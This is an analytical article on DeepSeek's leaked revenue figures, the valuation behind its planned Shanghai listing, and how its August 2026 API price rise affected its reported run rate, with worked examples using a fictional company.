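# DeepSeek's revenue growth and the valuation behind its planned Shanghai listing

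## DeepSeek, its products and the terms used to value it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models (software that answers questions, writes computer code and carries out tasks from written instructions) and publishes them for anyone to download. According to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, from September 2026, its revenue had reached a pace of $1 billion a year. Investors were then negotiating to buy shares at a price that valued the whole company at 500 billion yuan, about $75 billion.

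DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek首次融资名单浮出水面，腾讯、宁德时代或参投，但其更需要学会向C端收费* (2026) recounted that DeepSeek turned outside investors away until 2026 and relied entirely on High-Flyer's money. Reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, carried by Global Neighbours, adds that DeepSeek had a reputation for planning no stock market listing and for not pushing hard to sell anything. It took its first outside money in June 2026. In *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, Gordon (2026) thought DeepSeek did not really need the money, since the fund could pay for years of research, and pointed to reports that it was raising money because rivals were luring away its researchers with stock options and it needed something comparable to offer. By September it had hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare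 a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. The date, size and target value were still undecided, according to the Reuters report that TechNode (2026) summarized.

DeepSeek has a very small staff for its valuation. Both 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) and 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* report that it had about 300 employees in September 2026 and was hiring for 150 more positions.

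Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang told investors repeatedly in May that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to The Information, as relayed by 江 (2026) in *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿*, Liang told investors at a September meeting that raising revenue was not a priority, and most of the company's resources go into developing new models.

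### Three products, one of which earns money

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. DeepSeek releases models with *open weights*, meaning that it publishes this file and anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. DeepSeek earns nothing from the download, but other companies can earn a good deal. A cloud provider, for example, can run the model on its own machines, sell access to it and keep the money, so DeepSeek's fame is a poor guide to its revenue. In November, 财联社's *DeepSeek APP收费信号？* (2026) cited analysts at China Galaxy Securities, whose main reservation about the business was that open models spread quickly and are heavily used, but much of the resulting income goes to cloud platforms, resellers and the firms that build applications on them.

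The second product is a chatbot, available through a phone app or a website. It has no subscription or advertising, so it too earns nothing. 财能圈 (2026), in *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考*, cited figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that the chatbot had about 130 million monthly users in June 2026. It ranked third among Chinese AI apps, behind Doubao with 382 million and Qianwen with 167 million, and its audience had shrunk by 20.3% in a year.

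DeepSeek's chatbot may not stay free. In mid-November DeepSeek cut the longest message a user can send to about 40,000 characters, set a daily allowance and stopped letting people resume long conversations after seven idle days. A new version of the Android app then began showing what each exchange would have cost a paying developer. 陈 (2026) reported on 29 November, in *DeepSeek给免费对话标了价，谁先赚到钱*, that a plain "hello" was priced at 0.000528 yuan, or more than 12,000 greetings to the dollar. Ordinary users do not pay this, and DeepSeek had announced no plan to charge them. Because the figure is a selling price, DeepSeek's own cost of answering could be well below it.

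Nearly all the revenue comes from the *API* (application programming interface), which is paid access over the internet to a model running on DeepSeek's computers. The model can be the same one that the public uses for free. In August, DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro, its flagship, through the app, the website and the API at once, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). A person using the chatbot types one message at a time, whereas a company connects its own software to the API and can send thousands of requests automatically. In November DeepSeek (2026) expanded the API to include functions that its app provides alongside the model, such as web search, file reading and speech.

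DeepSeek bills API customers by the *token*, the unit of text that models read and write, roughly a short word or part of one. Input and output tokens have separate prices. For Flash, the smaller and cheaper of DeepSeek's two main models, 陈 gives a busy-hours price of 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. At those prices, summarizing a 3,000-token document in 500 tokens costs 0.006 yuan for the input and 0.004 yuan for the output, or 0.01 yuan in total. DeepSeek would have to do about 1.8 billion such jobs every day to take in $1 billion a year. The true number is certainly different, since customers also buy the more expensive V4-Pro and pay less outside busy hours, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much text DeepSeek must process to earn that much.

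### A small company with a large run rate

The financial terms are easier to follow using a fictional company with smaller numbers. The company, Pelham, has a handful of people and one translation model. It publishes the model's weights, runs a free translation website, and sells API access at a flat $2 per million tokens.

From January to August, Pelham's customers buy $10,000 worth of tokens a month. Then a software firm builds Pelham's model into its own product, and sales climb to $20,000 in September, $40,000 in October, $60,000 in November and $100,000 in December. By then Pelham is processing 50 billion tokens a month.

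*Annualized revenue*, or the *run rate*, is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a year. Pelham's December revenue multiplied by twelve gives a run rate of $1.2 million. Its *recognized revenue*, the amount recorded in the accounts for a stated period, is $300,000 for the year, a quarter of the run rate. Both figures are correct, and they differ because Pelham's sales grew during the year. If it had sold the same amount every month, they would be equal.

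A run rate also depends on the period chosen. If Pelham scales up the last three months instead of the last one, it gets $800,000. Reporters sometimes call a run rate "annual recurring revenue", a term from subscription software, where a customer typically signs up for a year. Most API customers instead pay for what they use, so the figure holds only as long as they stay. If the software firm switches to a competitor in January and Pelham's sales fall back to $10,000 a month, the run rate drops from $1.2 million to $120,000 in a few weeks.

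*Inference* means running a finished model to answer requests, as opposed to training a new one. Pelham spends $90,000 over the year on inference for its paying customers. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, before research, training and overheads. Pelham keeps $210,000 of its $300,000 revenue, so its gross margin is 70%. Inference for the free website adds another $60,000. If Pelham's accountants treat that as a direct cost, the gross margin for the whole company is 50%. Any company that runs a free service alongside a paid one can calculate gross margin in these two ways, so readers need to know which figure it is reporting.

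| Pelham's year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recognized revenue | $300,000 |
| Inference for paying customers | −$90,000 |
| Inference for the free website | −$60,000 |
| Training the next model | −$400,000 |
| Salaries and rent | −$350,000 |
| Result | −$600,000 |

Pelham therefore has a run rate of $1.2 million, revenue of $300,000 and a loss of $600,000 at the same time. The run rate is still useful to an investor because last year's accounts don't show what Pelham could earn at its current level of sales. If December's sales continue for a full year at the same 70% margin and the other three costs don't change, Pelham will have revenue of $1.2 million, paid inference costs of $360,000 and a profit of $30,000. That profit depends on the new customer staying and on Pelham settling for a next model that costs no more to train than the last.

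### From revenue to a price

An investor now offers Pelham $6 million for new shares, and the two sides agree that the company is worth $30 million before the investment. This is the *pre-money valuation*. Adding the $6 million in cash gives a *post-money valuation* of $36 million, and the investor owns a sixth of the company.

A *revenue multiple* is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Pelham has four, depending on which value and revenue are used. Its pre-money value is 25 times its run rate or 100 times its recognized revenue, and its post-money value is 30 times or 120 times. A seller would mention the 25 and a sceptic the 120, so a multiple is of little use unless the reader knows which value and revenue went into it.

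DeepSeek's own multiple has already moved in this way. In July 2026, 张 divided a valuation of $74 billion (500 billion yuan) by a run rate of about $500 million and got 148, in *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元*. By late September the valuation was the same but the reported run rate was $1 billion, so the multiple had halved. The 500 billion yuan is pre-money, as Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* reported in October, relaying a Reuters report on the round. Adding the roughly 100 billion yuan of new money would give a post-money value of about 600 billion yuan and a multiple nearer 90.

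The July article gave 500 billion yuan as $74 billion, and a September Reuters report carried by WDEZ gave it as $75 billion. The agreed amount, which is in yuan, did not change, but its dollar equivalent varies with the exchange rate and rounding. From here on, conversions use the rate in 江's article of 24 September, 6.713 yuan to the dollar, except where a quoted source has done its own. At that rate, 500 billion yuan is $74.48 billion, just below the point where it would round up to $75 billion.

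Investors have therefore valued DeepSeek at roughly 75 times its run rate, before counting their new money. If revenue stayed at $1 billion a year, the company would need about 75 years to earn back that price even if all its revenue were profit, which is far from the case. A price of 500 billion yuan can be reasonable only if revenue grows much larger within a reasonable time and enough of it is left after the cost of inference and of training each new model.

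## What has been reported about DeepSeek's revenue

DeepSeek has not published any accounts, so the $1 billion in that calculation comes from other sources. Nearly everything outsiders know about its revenue comes from three articles that The Information, an American subscription news site, ran between July and September 2026, each based on unnamed sources. Two of the articles gave run rates and one gave revenue for a stated period, and the figures seem at first to conflict. DeepSeek was reportedly earning at a pace of $400–500 million a year by mid-July, but took in only about $71 million between January and the end of July.

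### Three leaks in ten weeks

On 14 July (already 15 July in China), The Information reported that API sales had recently brought DeepSeek's annualized revenue to between $400 million and $500 million, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. That range is wide for a company that bills every token automatically and presumably knows its exact sales. Perhaps the sources rounded the number to protect themselves, or perhaps sales were growing so fast that the figure changed from week to week. "Recently" could mean June or the first days of July. The Information's headline described revenue as nearing $500 million, and the widely repeated multiple of 148 times revenue also uses the top of the range. At $400 million, the multiple would have been 185.

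Six weeks later, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put total revenue for January to July at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), citing two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. They also had figures for net loss and profit margins over the same seven months, so they had probably seen internal accounts or a summary of them. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, classes the 475 million yuan as recognized revenue, which is the natural reading. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*.

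That headline wrongly calls the tenfold increase year-on-year growth, which would mean a comparison with January to July 2025. The Information compared the first seven months of 2026 with all of 2025, so "tenfold" understates the growth in monthly revenue. Revenue for 2025 was a tenth of the 475 million yuan reported for those seven months, or about 4 million yuan a month. From January to July 2026 it averaged about 68 million yuan a month, about 17 times as much.

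On 24 September, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months before. Liang gave investors the figure at a recent meeting, according to two people with direct knowledge. 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* reports that the meeting had strict confidentiality terms. Someone who heard the figure there probably broke those terms by repeating it.

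Liang's figure is the only one of these attributed to a named person, and he is in a position to know. But it reached the public third hand, and it is unclear which days or weeks he scaled up to a year. A run rate of $1 billion would be about $83 million (559 million yuan) a month, more than DeepSeek earned in total from January to July. Some of the increase came from DeepSeek's August price rise.

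Dozens of headlines have since carried these numbers. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* repeated the July range, The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* the August total, and 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026) the September run rate. All of them credit The Information, so they add no evidence to the original reports.

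| Published (2026) | Figure | What it measures | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | $400–500 million a year | Run rate, reached "recently" | Three unnamed people |
| 25 August | 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) | Revenue for January to July | Two unnamed people who knew the financial data |
| 25 August | About 47.5 million yuan ($7 million) | Revenue for all of 2025, worked out from "roughly tenfold" | The same two people |
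| 24 September | $1 billion a year | Run rate | Liang, through two unnamed people |

### An analyst's estimate

Sacra has published its own run rates of $12 million for the end of 2025, $450 million for July 2026, $500 million for August and $1 billion for September, the last of which it presents as an estimate. An analyst's estimate is normally weaker evidence than a chief executive's number. Liang can check his company's billing records, and if he gets the figure wrong, he misinforms prospective investors. An outside analyst has to work from prices, usage data and press reports, and can make an honest mistake about any of them. A forecast is weaker still because it also requires an assumption about how fast sales will grow.

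Sacra appears to have assembled its revenue series largely from the leaked reports, which would explain why the figures agree. Its July figure is the midpoint of The Information's range, its September figure equals Liang's, and its total for January to July matches The Information's exactly.

One check that doesn't rely on figures from DeepSeek's investors comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Weekly use of DeepSeek's models there rose from 0.31 trillion tokens in early January to 10.5 trillion in late July, about a 34-fold increase, or about 70% a month. OpenRouter is only one sales channel, and other companies also serve DeepSeek's open models through it. If DeepSeek's revenue had grown at the same steady pace and totaled 475 million yuan by the end of July, the July run rate would have been about $360 million, slightly below the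 reported range.

No later revenue figure has followed. Sacra's profile covers events into November, including DeepSeek's count of 1.54 million daily users on 4 November for Harness, its application for running AI agents, but its latest revenue figure is from September. By early December, the $1 billion figure was more than two months old, a long time for a business whose run rate had reportedly doubled in not much longer than that.

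### Making the July and August figures fit

DeepSeek's revenue of 475 million yuan over seven months equals an average annual rate of 814 million yuan, or about $121 million, which is less than a third of the run rate reported in July. The seven-month total and the July run rate can both be correct only if most of the revenue came near the end of the period.

To estimate how steep the rise was, suppose that revenue doubled every month. If January's revenue was x, the seven months add up to x + 2x + 4x + 8x + 16x + 32x + 64x, or 127x. For a total of 475 million yuan, January's revenue would have been about 3.7 million yuan, and repeated doubling gives the other months.

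| Month of 2026 | Revenue if it doubled monthly (million yuan) | Run rate for that month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.7 | 7 |
| February | 7.5 | 13 |
| March | 15.0 | 27 |
| April | 29.9 | 53 |
| May | 59.8 | 107 |
| June | 119.7 | 214 |
| July | 239.4 | 428 |

The calculated July run rate falls inside the reported range, and the January figure is close to the 2025 average of 4 million yuan a month. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the calculation used only the seven-month total and the assumption of doubling.

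Other growth rates fit less well. If revenue had grown 50% a month, July's run rate would have been only $301 million, and January's revenue would have been nearly four times the 2025 monthly average. If revenue had tripled every month, July's run rate would have been $566 million, but January's revenue would have been just 0.4 million yuan, about a ninth of the 2025 average. Steady growth of between 87% and 143% a month would put the run rate for July as a whole between $400 million and $500 million. Rates in the upper part of that range are less plausible because they also require January's revenue to have been well below the 2025 average.

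DeepSeek started from almost no revenue, so doubling it every month for half a year is less extraordinary than it would be for a large company. On this path, DeepSeek was still earning only 30 million yuan (about $4.5 million) in April, from models that many developers already knew.

The Information published its July article before the middle of the month, so its sources cannot have been describing all of July. June was the last complete month, and its run rate in the table is $214 million, about half of what the sources reported.

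If June had instead already reached the bottom of the range, a run rate of $400 million, sales that month would have been 224 million yuan. If July was no worse, the two months together brought in about 448 million yuan, leaving only 27 million for January to May, or roughly 5.5 million a month. Sales would have had to stay close to their 2025 level through May and then jump about fortyfold in June. With a June run rate above $424 million, June and July alone would have exceeded the seven-month total, which is impossible if the figures measure the same thing.

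The most likely explanation is that someone at DeepSeek annualized sales from a very short and very recent period. When sales double over a month, they are much higher in its last days than in its first. If the growth was smooth, sales would have been running at about $400 million a year on 14 July and almost $600 million by 31 July. The lower end of the July range therefore agrees with the August accounts, provided that the run rate was based on a few days or perhaps a week in July. A run rate of $500 million by the middle of July is much harder to reconcile with those accounts.

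Sacra's figures are similarly hard to reconcile. It reports a run rate of $12 million in December and $450 million in July, and revenue of $70.7 million for January to July. Growth at a constant monthly rate would have produced about $90 million. The figures can still be right if sales grew slowly in the winter and then accelerated. The July run rate implies $37.5 million of revenue in that month, which leaves about $33 million for January to June.

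Revenue would have had to grow about 53% a month to rise from 239 million yuan in July to 559 million in September. That is slower than the pace needed to explain the first seven months, even with the price rise. Had revenue kept doubling each month, the September run rate would have been $1.7 billion. Liang's figure is therefore easier to believe than the July range, at least on arithmetic alone.

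DeepSeek's 2026 revenue will be well below its annual run rate, even if Liang's number is exactly right. If DeepSeek kept selling at an annual pace of $1 billion from September to December, and August's revenue fell between July's and September's, revenue for the year would be about 3.0–3.3 billion yuan, or $440–490 million.

### Other things that could open a gap

Fast growth and a short measuring period can explain most of the difference, but a run rate can also exceed recognized revenue because the two count different things.

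According to Sacra, customers of DeepSeek's API pay in advance by topping up a balance, which they spend as they use tokens. If a customer deposits 10,000 yuan on 30 June and uses 1,000 yuan's worth by the end of July, DeepSeek has received 10,000 yuan in cash but earned only 1,000, because it still owes the customer the remaining service. A run rate based on deposits would therefore be higher than one based on use whenever customers' balances were growing.

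For a company growing this fast, the effect could be very large. If revenue followed the doubling path and customers always ended a month with enough credit for the next one, they would have used 120 million yuan of credit in June and finished the month with 239 million for July. Since they started June with 120 million, they must have deposited 239 million during the month. Annualized, those deposits would come to $428 million, which is well within the July range and twice the annualized rate of June's actual revenue. No one has reported that DeepSeek calculated its run rate this way, but if it did, every figure in the July and August articles could be accurate without a last-minute surge in July.

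Another possibility is that the run rate used list prices, as an earlier DeepSeek calculation did. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025) described figures that DeepSeek released for one 24-hour period at the end of February 2025. DeepSeek called the margin theoretical and admitted that its actual revenue was substantially lower. According to Sacra, the calculation assumed that DeepSeek billed all of the day's traffic at the full list price. A run rate calculated this way would include money that DeepSeek never receives, such as charges for use of its free chatbot. DeepSeek was open about the assumption in 2025, and there is no sign that Liang used it in September 2026.

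Value-added tax makes a smaller difference. Companies exclude it from revenue because they collect it for the government, but a total of customers' payments may include it. China's rate for information technology services is 6%, so removing the tax would lower a $450 million run rate to about $425 million. The reduction would be smaller if many customers are abroad, since exported services can be exempt.

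The figure also depends on which companies in a group it covers. If a foreign subsidiary sold access to overseas customers, a run rate for the whole group would include those sales, while accounts for the Chinese parent alone would not. Nothing published so far establishes which companies The Information's sources were counting in July or in August.

My best reading of all this would be a guess about DeepSeek's bookkeeping, so it is safer to stay with the arithmetic.

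On that basis, the August total, the bottom of the July range and the September run rate are consistent with one another. The top of the July range fits only if something like prepaid credit explains the difference.

### Who gains from a leak

All three articles appeared while DeepSeek was selling shares. It closed its first round in mid-June, according to The Information. The July article came out a month later, and its headline linked revenue to the next fundraising and the listing. The second round was well under way by late August, and by 24 September DeepSeek was trying to close it before the end of October.

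High revenue figures help a company that is seeking a valuation of 500 billion yuan. They also help the investors who bought in June at a valuation of less than 400 billion, since a successful second round raises the value of their shares. 金融界 reports that most outside investors in the June round received no voting rights but did get a preferential right to invest in later rounds and priority access to financial information, so many of them would have had the revenue figures.

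Investors who want to use that last right to buy more shares would prefer a low price, so they have little reason to spread good news before the price is final. The sources could also have been people at a bank or at a fund that was still deciding whether to invest, or someone who likes talking to reporters. The timing is a reason to be cautious about the figures, but it does not show who leaked them or whether they might be too high or too low.

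The August figures are the most credible of the set because they are awkward for DeepSeek. Someone promoting the company would have had little reason to correct the impression that it was a $500 million business, but the August article reported that DeepSeek took in $71 million in seven months and lost more than that. The article also reported a very favorable margin on API sales, so it was hardly an attack on the company. Detailed figures that include both good and bad news are harder to invent than a single round run rate, and easier for other investors to contradict.

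Liang had an obvious interest in giving a high number in September, but he was speaking to investors who could ask to see the accounts before paying. CITIC Securities had also already begun examining the company for the listing, 金融界 reported. Liang told the investors that revenue was not a priority, which makes it less likely that he was trying to impress them with it. An outright false figure seems unlikely. He is much more likely to have picked a favourable period, as executives often do when they quote a run rate.

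DeepSeek's finance department was also very new. The company began advertising for a chief financial officer in February 2025 but did not have one until 21 September 2026, when Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures, started work. It produced the July and August figures without a finance chief, and Yan had been in the job for three days when the $1 billion figure was published. This is a reason to expect some of the numbers to change once accountants have gone through the books, though it does not mean they are wrong.

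### What the figures can support

The leaks are reliable enough to show roughly how big DeepSeek's business is and that it is growing. Even if the true run rate was 30% below Liang's figure, it would be $700 million, about a hundred times the company's revenue for all of 2025. No plausible adjustment for tax, prepaid credit or the choice of an unusually strong week would eliminate that growth.

Run-rate figures are much less useful for judging whether the revenue will last. Sacra points out that a developer can often move from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing a web address and model name in their software. Leaving DeepSeek for a competitor with a compatible service can be just as easy. A run rate counts a customer trying the API for a week the same as one who has built a product around it, and only revenue from later months can show which customers stayed.

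It is also unclear how many customers DeepSeek depends on. Sacra describes the paying customers as mainly researchers, cost-conscious startups and brokers that resell API access. One broker's account might serve thousands of small users or a single large one. If a few brokers account for half of DeepSeek's sales, one of them could remove a noticeable part of the $1 billion by sending its traffic elsewhere. Tencent, NetEase and JD.com all bought shares in June, and if any of them also pays for the API, some of the revenue comes from DeepSeek's own shareholders, which can't be determined from the reported totals.

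An audit would address some of these questions, because auditors check that sales took place, that the company recorded them in the right period and that it disclosed dealings with its shareholders. DeepSeek planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December 2026 and to apply for a listing around the turn of the year, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). The article also describes June guidance from the Shanghai Stock Exchange that requires AI model developers to disclose their user numbers and how heavily customers use their models. Outsiders could use those figures to compare DeepSeek's revenue with the amount of work its models do.

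Financial statements that DeepSeek finishes in December might cover the first nine months of 2026, but not the full year. If July's revenue was near 239 million yuan, August's was at least as high and September's reached the $1 billion annual pace, the nine-month total should be between about 1.3 and 1.6 billion yuan. A total much below 1.3 billion would suggest that Liang had extrapolated from a few unusually good days or had counted money that DeepSeek had not yet earned.

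## Published prices: how much of the growth came from charging more

DeepSeek raised its API prices on 17 August 2026, between the July report of a $400–500 million run rate and Liang's September figure of $1 billion. A run rate can double because customers use the models twice as much or because they pay twice as much for the same use. The cause matters because growth in use can continue for years, while competitors' price cuts soon limit how much more DeepSeek can charge. DeepSeek publishes its prices, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much of the growth came from raising them.

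### How an API bill is built

DeepSeek's public price list, *Models & Pricing*, gives one output price and two input prices for each model. The two input prices matter most for agents, programs that use a model to carry out a long task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase. The model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so at every step the agent resends the whole history of the job with the newest result added at the end.

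Most of what the model reads is therefore text it has already processed. Franzen (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that an agent may reread far more old code, instructions and conversation than it reads new material. DeepSeek saves the model's intermediate calculations and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. This is called a *cache hit*, and the repeated text costs a small fraction of the price of new input. Output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer, costs the most because the model has to produce it one token at a time.

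DeepSeek charges twice as much for everything at peak hours, which are 9:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. These are only 35 of the week's 168 hours, but Chinese offices are busy then. In New York they fall late in the evening and before dawn, so American customers do most of their daytime work at the lower price, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) by Yotta Labs, which sells computing power and access to models. DeepSeek deducts each charge from the customer's balance at the price in force that day, so topping up before a rise does not lock in the old price.

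Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 50 steps, and the job's history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The average request then contains about 50,000 tokens, so the 50 requests total about 2.5 million input tokens. Only about 80,000 of those are new, and the other roughly 2.4 million are cache hits. The model also writes 20,000 tokens of output. The table shows what this job costs on V4-Pro at the old prices from 张's *DeepSeek宣布API涨价* and the new ones from 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026).

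| Bug fix on V4-Pro | Tokens | Before 17 August (yuan) | After, off-peak (yuan) | After, peak (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,400,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| New input | 80,000 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Output | 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Total | | 0.42 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The bill rises to 2.4 times its old level off-peak and 4.7 times at peak. Cached input's share of the bill grows from a seventh to more than a third. On Flash, the cost of the same job rises from 0.17 yuan to 0.33 off-peak and 0.66 at peak, about 2.0 and 3.9 times the old cost.

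### Prices from April to November

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April as two preview models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Pro has always cost more than Flash. The launch prices in the table below come from Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*.

| Yuan per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash at launch | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
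| V4-Pro at launch | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| V4-Flash after the spring cuts | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| V4-Pro after the spring cuts | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| V4-Flash from 17 August, off-peak / peak | 0.05 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 9 |
| V4-Pro from 17 August, off-peak / peak | 0.15 / 0.3 | 4.5 / 9 | 13.5 / 27 |
| V4.1-Flash from 10 September, off-peak / peak | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 8 |

V4-Pro's launch prices lasted only a few days. DeepSeek introduced a 75% promotional discount, initially set to end on 5 May, and cut the price of cache hits on all its models by 90% (Parameter, 2026). On 22 May it removed the promotion's end date and made the discount permanent, according to a comparison of the company's price page with press reports in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026). The decision set off a price war among Chinese developers, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour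 surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026).

By the end of June DeepSeek was planning to charge more again. It originally planned a surcharge that would double the usual price only at busy hours, every day of the week. Jiang reported that V4-Pro output would have cost $1.77 per million tokens at peak. Zieminski found on 5 August that DeepSeek had not yet set a date for the surcharge, although several articles claimed it had started in mid-July with the official release of V4.

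The surcharge never took effect in that form. *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (Zhang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek announced on 6 August that it would raise its prices. DeepSeek published the new list a week later. Peak prices were still double the off-peak ones, but off-peak prices had also risen, so customers who ran every job off-peak would still pay more than before.

For V4-Pro, the August price rise mostly reversed the spring discount. Output at peak cost slightly more than at launch, and new input cost less. The bug fix would have cost 3.84 yuan at launch prices, almost twice what it cost at peak in August. DeepSeek had never discounted new input or output on Flash, so the August rise made both more expensive than at any time since launch. Cached input on Flash still cost less than at launch, even at peak. The bug fix would have cost 0.60 yuan on Flash at launch prices,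 more than it cost off-peak in August and slightly less than it cost at peak.

The August prices for Flash lasted 24 days. On 10 September DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and cut the bill for the bug fix by 37%, to 0.21 yuan off-peak and 0.42 at peak. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the cut to a more efficient design, which needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space to store calculations for reuse. It also announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new Flash model and charge Flash prices for them. It dropped this plan before that date and kept V4-Pro at its August prices "in response to user demand" (DeepSeek's *Change Log*, 2026).

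Token prices have not changed since September. DeepSeek kept them the same for an updated Flash model in October, and the peak prices that 陈 quoted on 29 November were the same as in September. DeepSeek charges fees on top of the token charges for the search and file functions it added to the API in November.

### What "2.3 to 4.5 times" refers to

Only DeepSeek's output prices rose to 2.3 to 4.5 times their old level in August. The Information's report on the $1 billion run rate described the rise as 2.3 to 4.5 times, and most outlets repeated this as the size of the increase. The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026), for example, describes DeepSeek as "hiking model costs by 2.3 to 4.5 times". Taken literally, that would put prices at 3.3 to 5.5 times their old level, which does not match DeepSeek's price list.

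| New price as a multiple of the old | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both models | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| New input, both models | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cached input, V4-Flash | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cached input, V4-Pro | 6 | 12 |

Other headlines contain the same confusion. 刘's *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* (2026) gives a rise of up to 11 times, which refers to V4-Pro's cached input, whose new price is 12 times the old one. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that V4-Flash's output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours. The new price is 4.7 times the old one in dollars but 4.5 times in yuan, because DeepSeek's dollar prices are not an exact conversion of its yuan prices.

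The range was also out of date for Flash by the time The Information's article appeared on 24 September. V4.1-Flash costs one to two times as much for input as V4-Flash did before August, and two to four times as much for output.

### Price and volume

Revenue is the average price multiplied by the amount of use, so dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in price gives the growth in use. DeepSeek's run rate doubled if it started from $500 million, and grew to 2.5 times its starting level if it started from $400 million. If prices rose to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level, paid use was between 0.44 times its July level (2 ÷ 4.5), a fall of 56%, and 1.09 times that level (2.5 ÷ 2.3), a rise of 9%.

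That result is surprising for a company whose revenue had been roughly doubling every month. It depends on the assumptions that customers used the same models in the same way as before, that all of them paid the new prices, and that July is a fair starting point.

The first assumption matters most, because customers don't pay a single price. The bug fix gives a more realistic average price than the output price alone, since it includes cached and new input. The table below uses it to estimate how much usage must have changed for revenue to grow 2 to 2.5 times. One column assumes that half of the work falls in peak hours, and the other assumes about a fifth, which is the share if work is spread evenly over the week.

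| Model used in July, then in September | Use compared with July, half at peak | Use compared with July, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, then V4-Pro | 0.57–0.71 | 0.70–0.88 |
| V4-Flash, then V4-Flash at August prices | 0.68–0.85 | 0.84–1.05 |
| V4-Flash, then V4.1-Flash | 1.08–1.35 | 1.34–1.67 |
| V4-Pro, then V4.1-Flash | 2.7–3.4 | 3.3–4.2 |

The last row covers customers who switched from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. The bug fix cost them 0.42 yuan in July. In September it cost 0.42 yuan at peak and half that off-peak, so their price did not rise. If every customer had switched, use would have had to grow about threefold to produce the reported revenue. DeepSeek has not said how its sales divide between the two models, and of all the missing data, this adds the most uncertainty to the estimate.

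The true mix is probably closer to the first three rows. The $1 billion figure came out only two weeks after V4.1-Flash went on sale, and Liang had given it at a meeting some time before that. Some or all of the revenue he annualized may have been earned before 10 September, while V4-Flash customers were still paying August prices.

The new public prices apply to anyone with an ordinary account, but a large customer could have a private contract and might not pay them. If a third of V4-Pro use had stayed at the old price, the range in the first row would rise from 0.57–0.71 to 0.74–0.93, but use would still have fallen.

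July is an awkward baseline because use was growing so quickly. If the run rate was $400 million on 14 July and use kept doubling every month, the run rate would have been about $850 million by 17 August, before prices rose. If it then reached only $1 billion at 2.3 to 4.5 times the price, use must have fallen by between half and three quarters in about a month. Such a large fall is hard to believe, so growth had probably slowed before the price rise, or many customers had moved to Flash.

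The price rise probably accounts for most of the revenue growth between July and September, and paid use was probably near its July level or moderately above it. Even at the top of the third row's range, use grew by about two thirds in roughly two months, whereas doubling every month would have quadrupled it. Earlier in the year, list prices fell or stayed level from late April until August, so revenue growth over those months came from more use, helped perhaps by customers choosing the more expensive of the two models.

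### Liang's claim that no customers left

Liang told the investors in September that the price rise had not driven customers away and that demand was still strong, according to 张, relaying The Information. His statement about customers is compatible with the flat or falling token use calculated above, because a company that halves its use of the API is still a customer.

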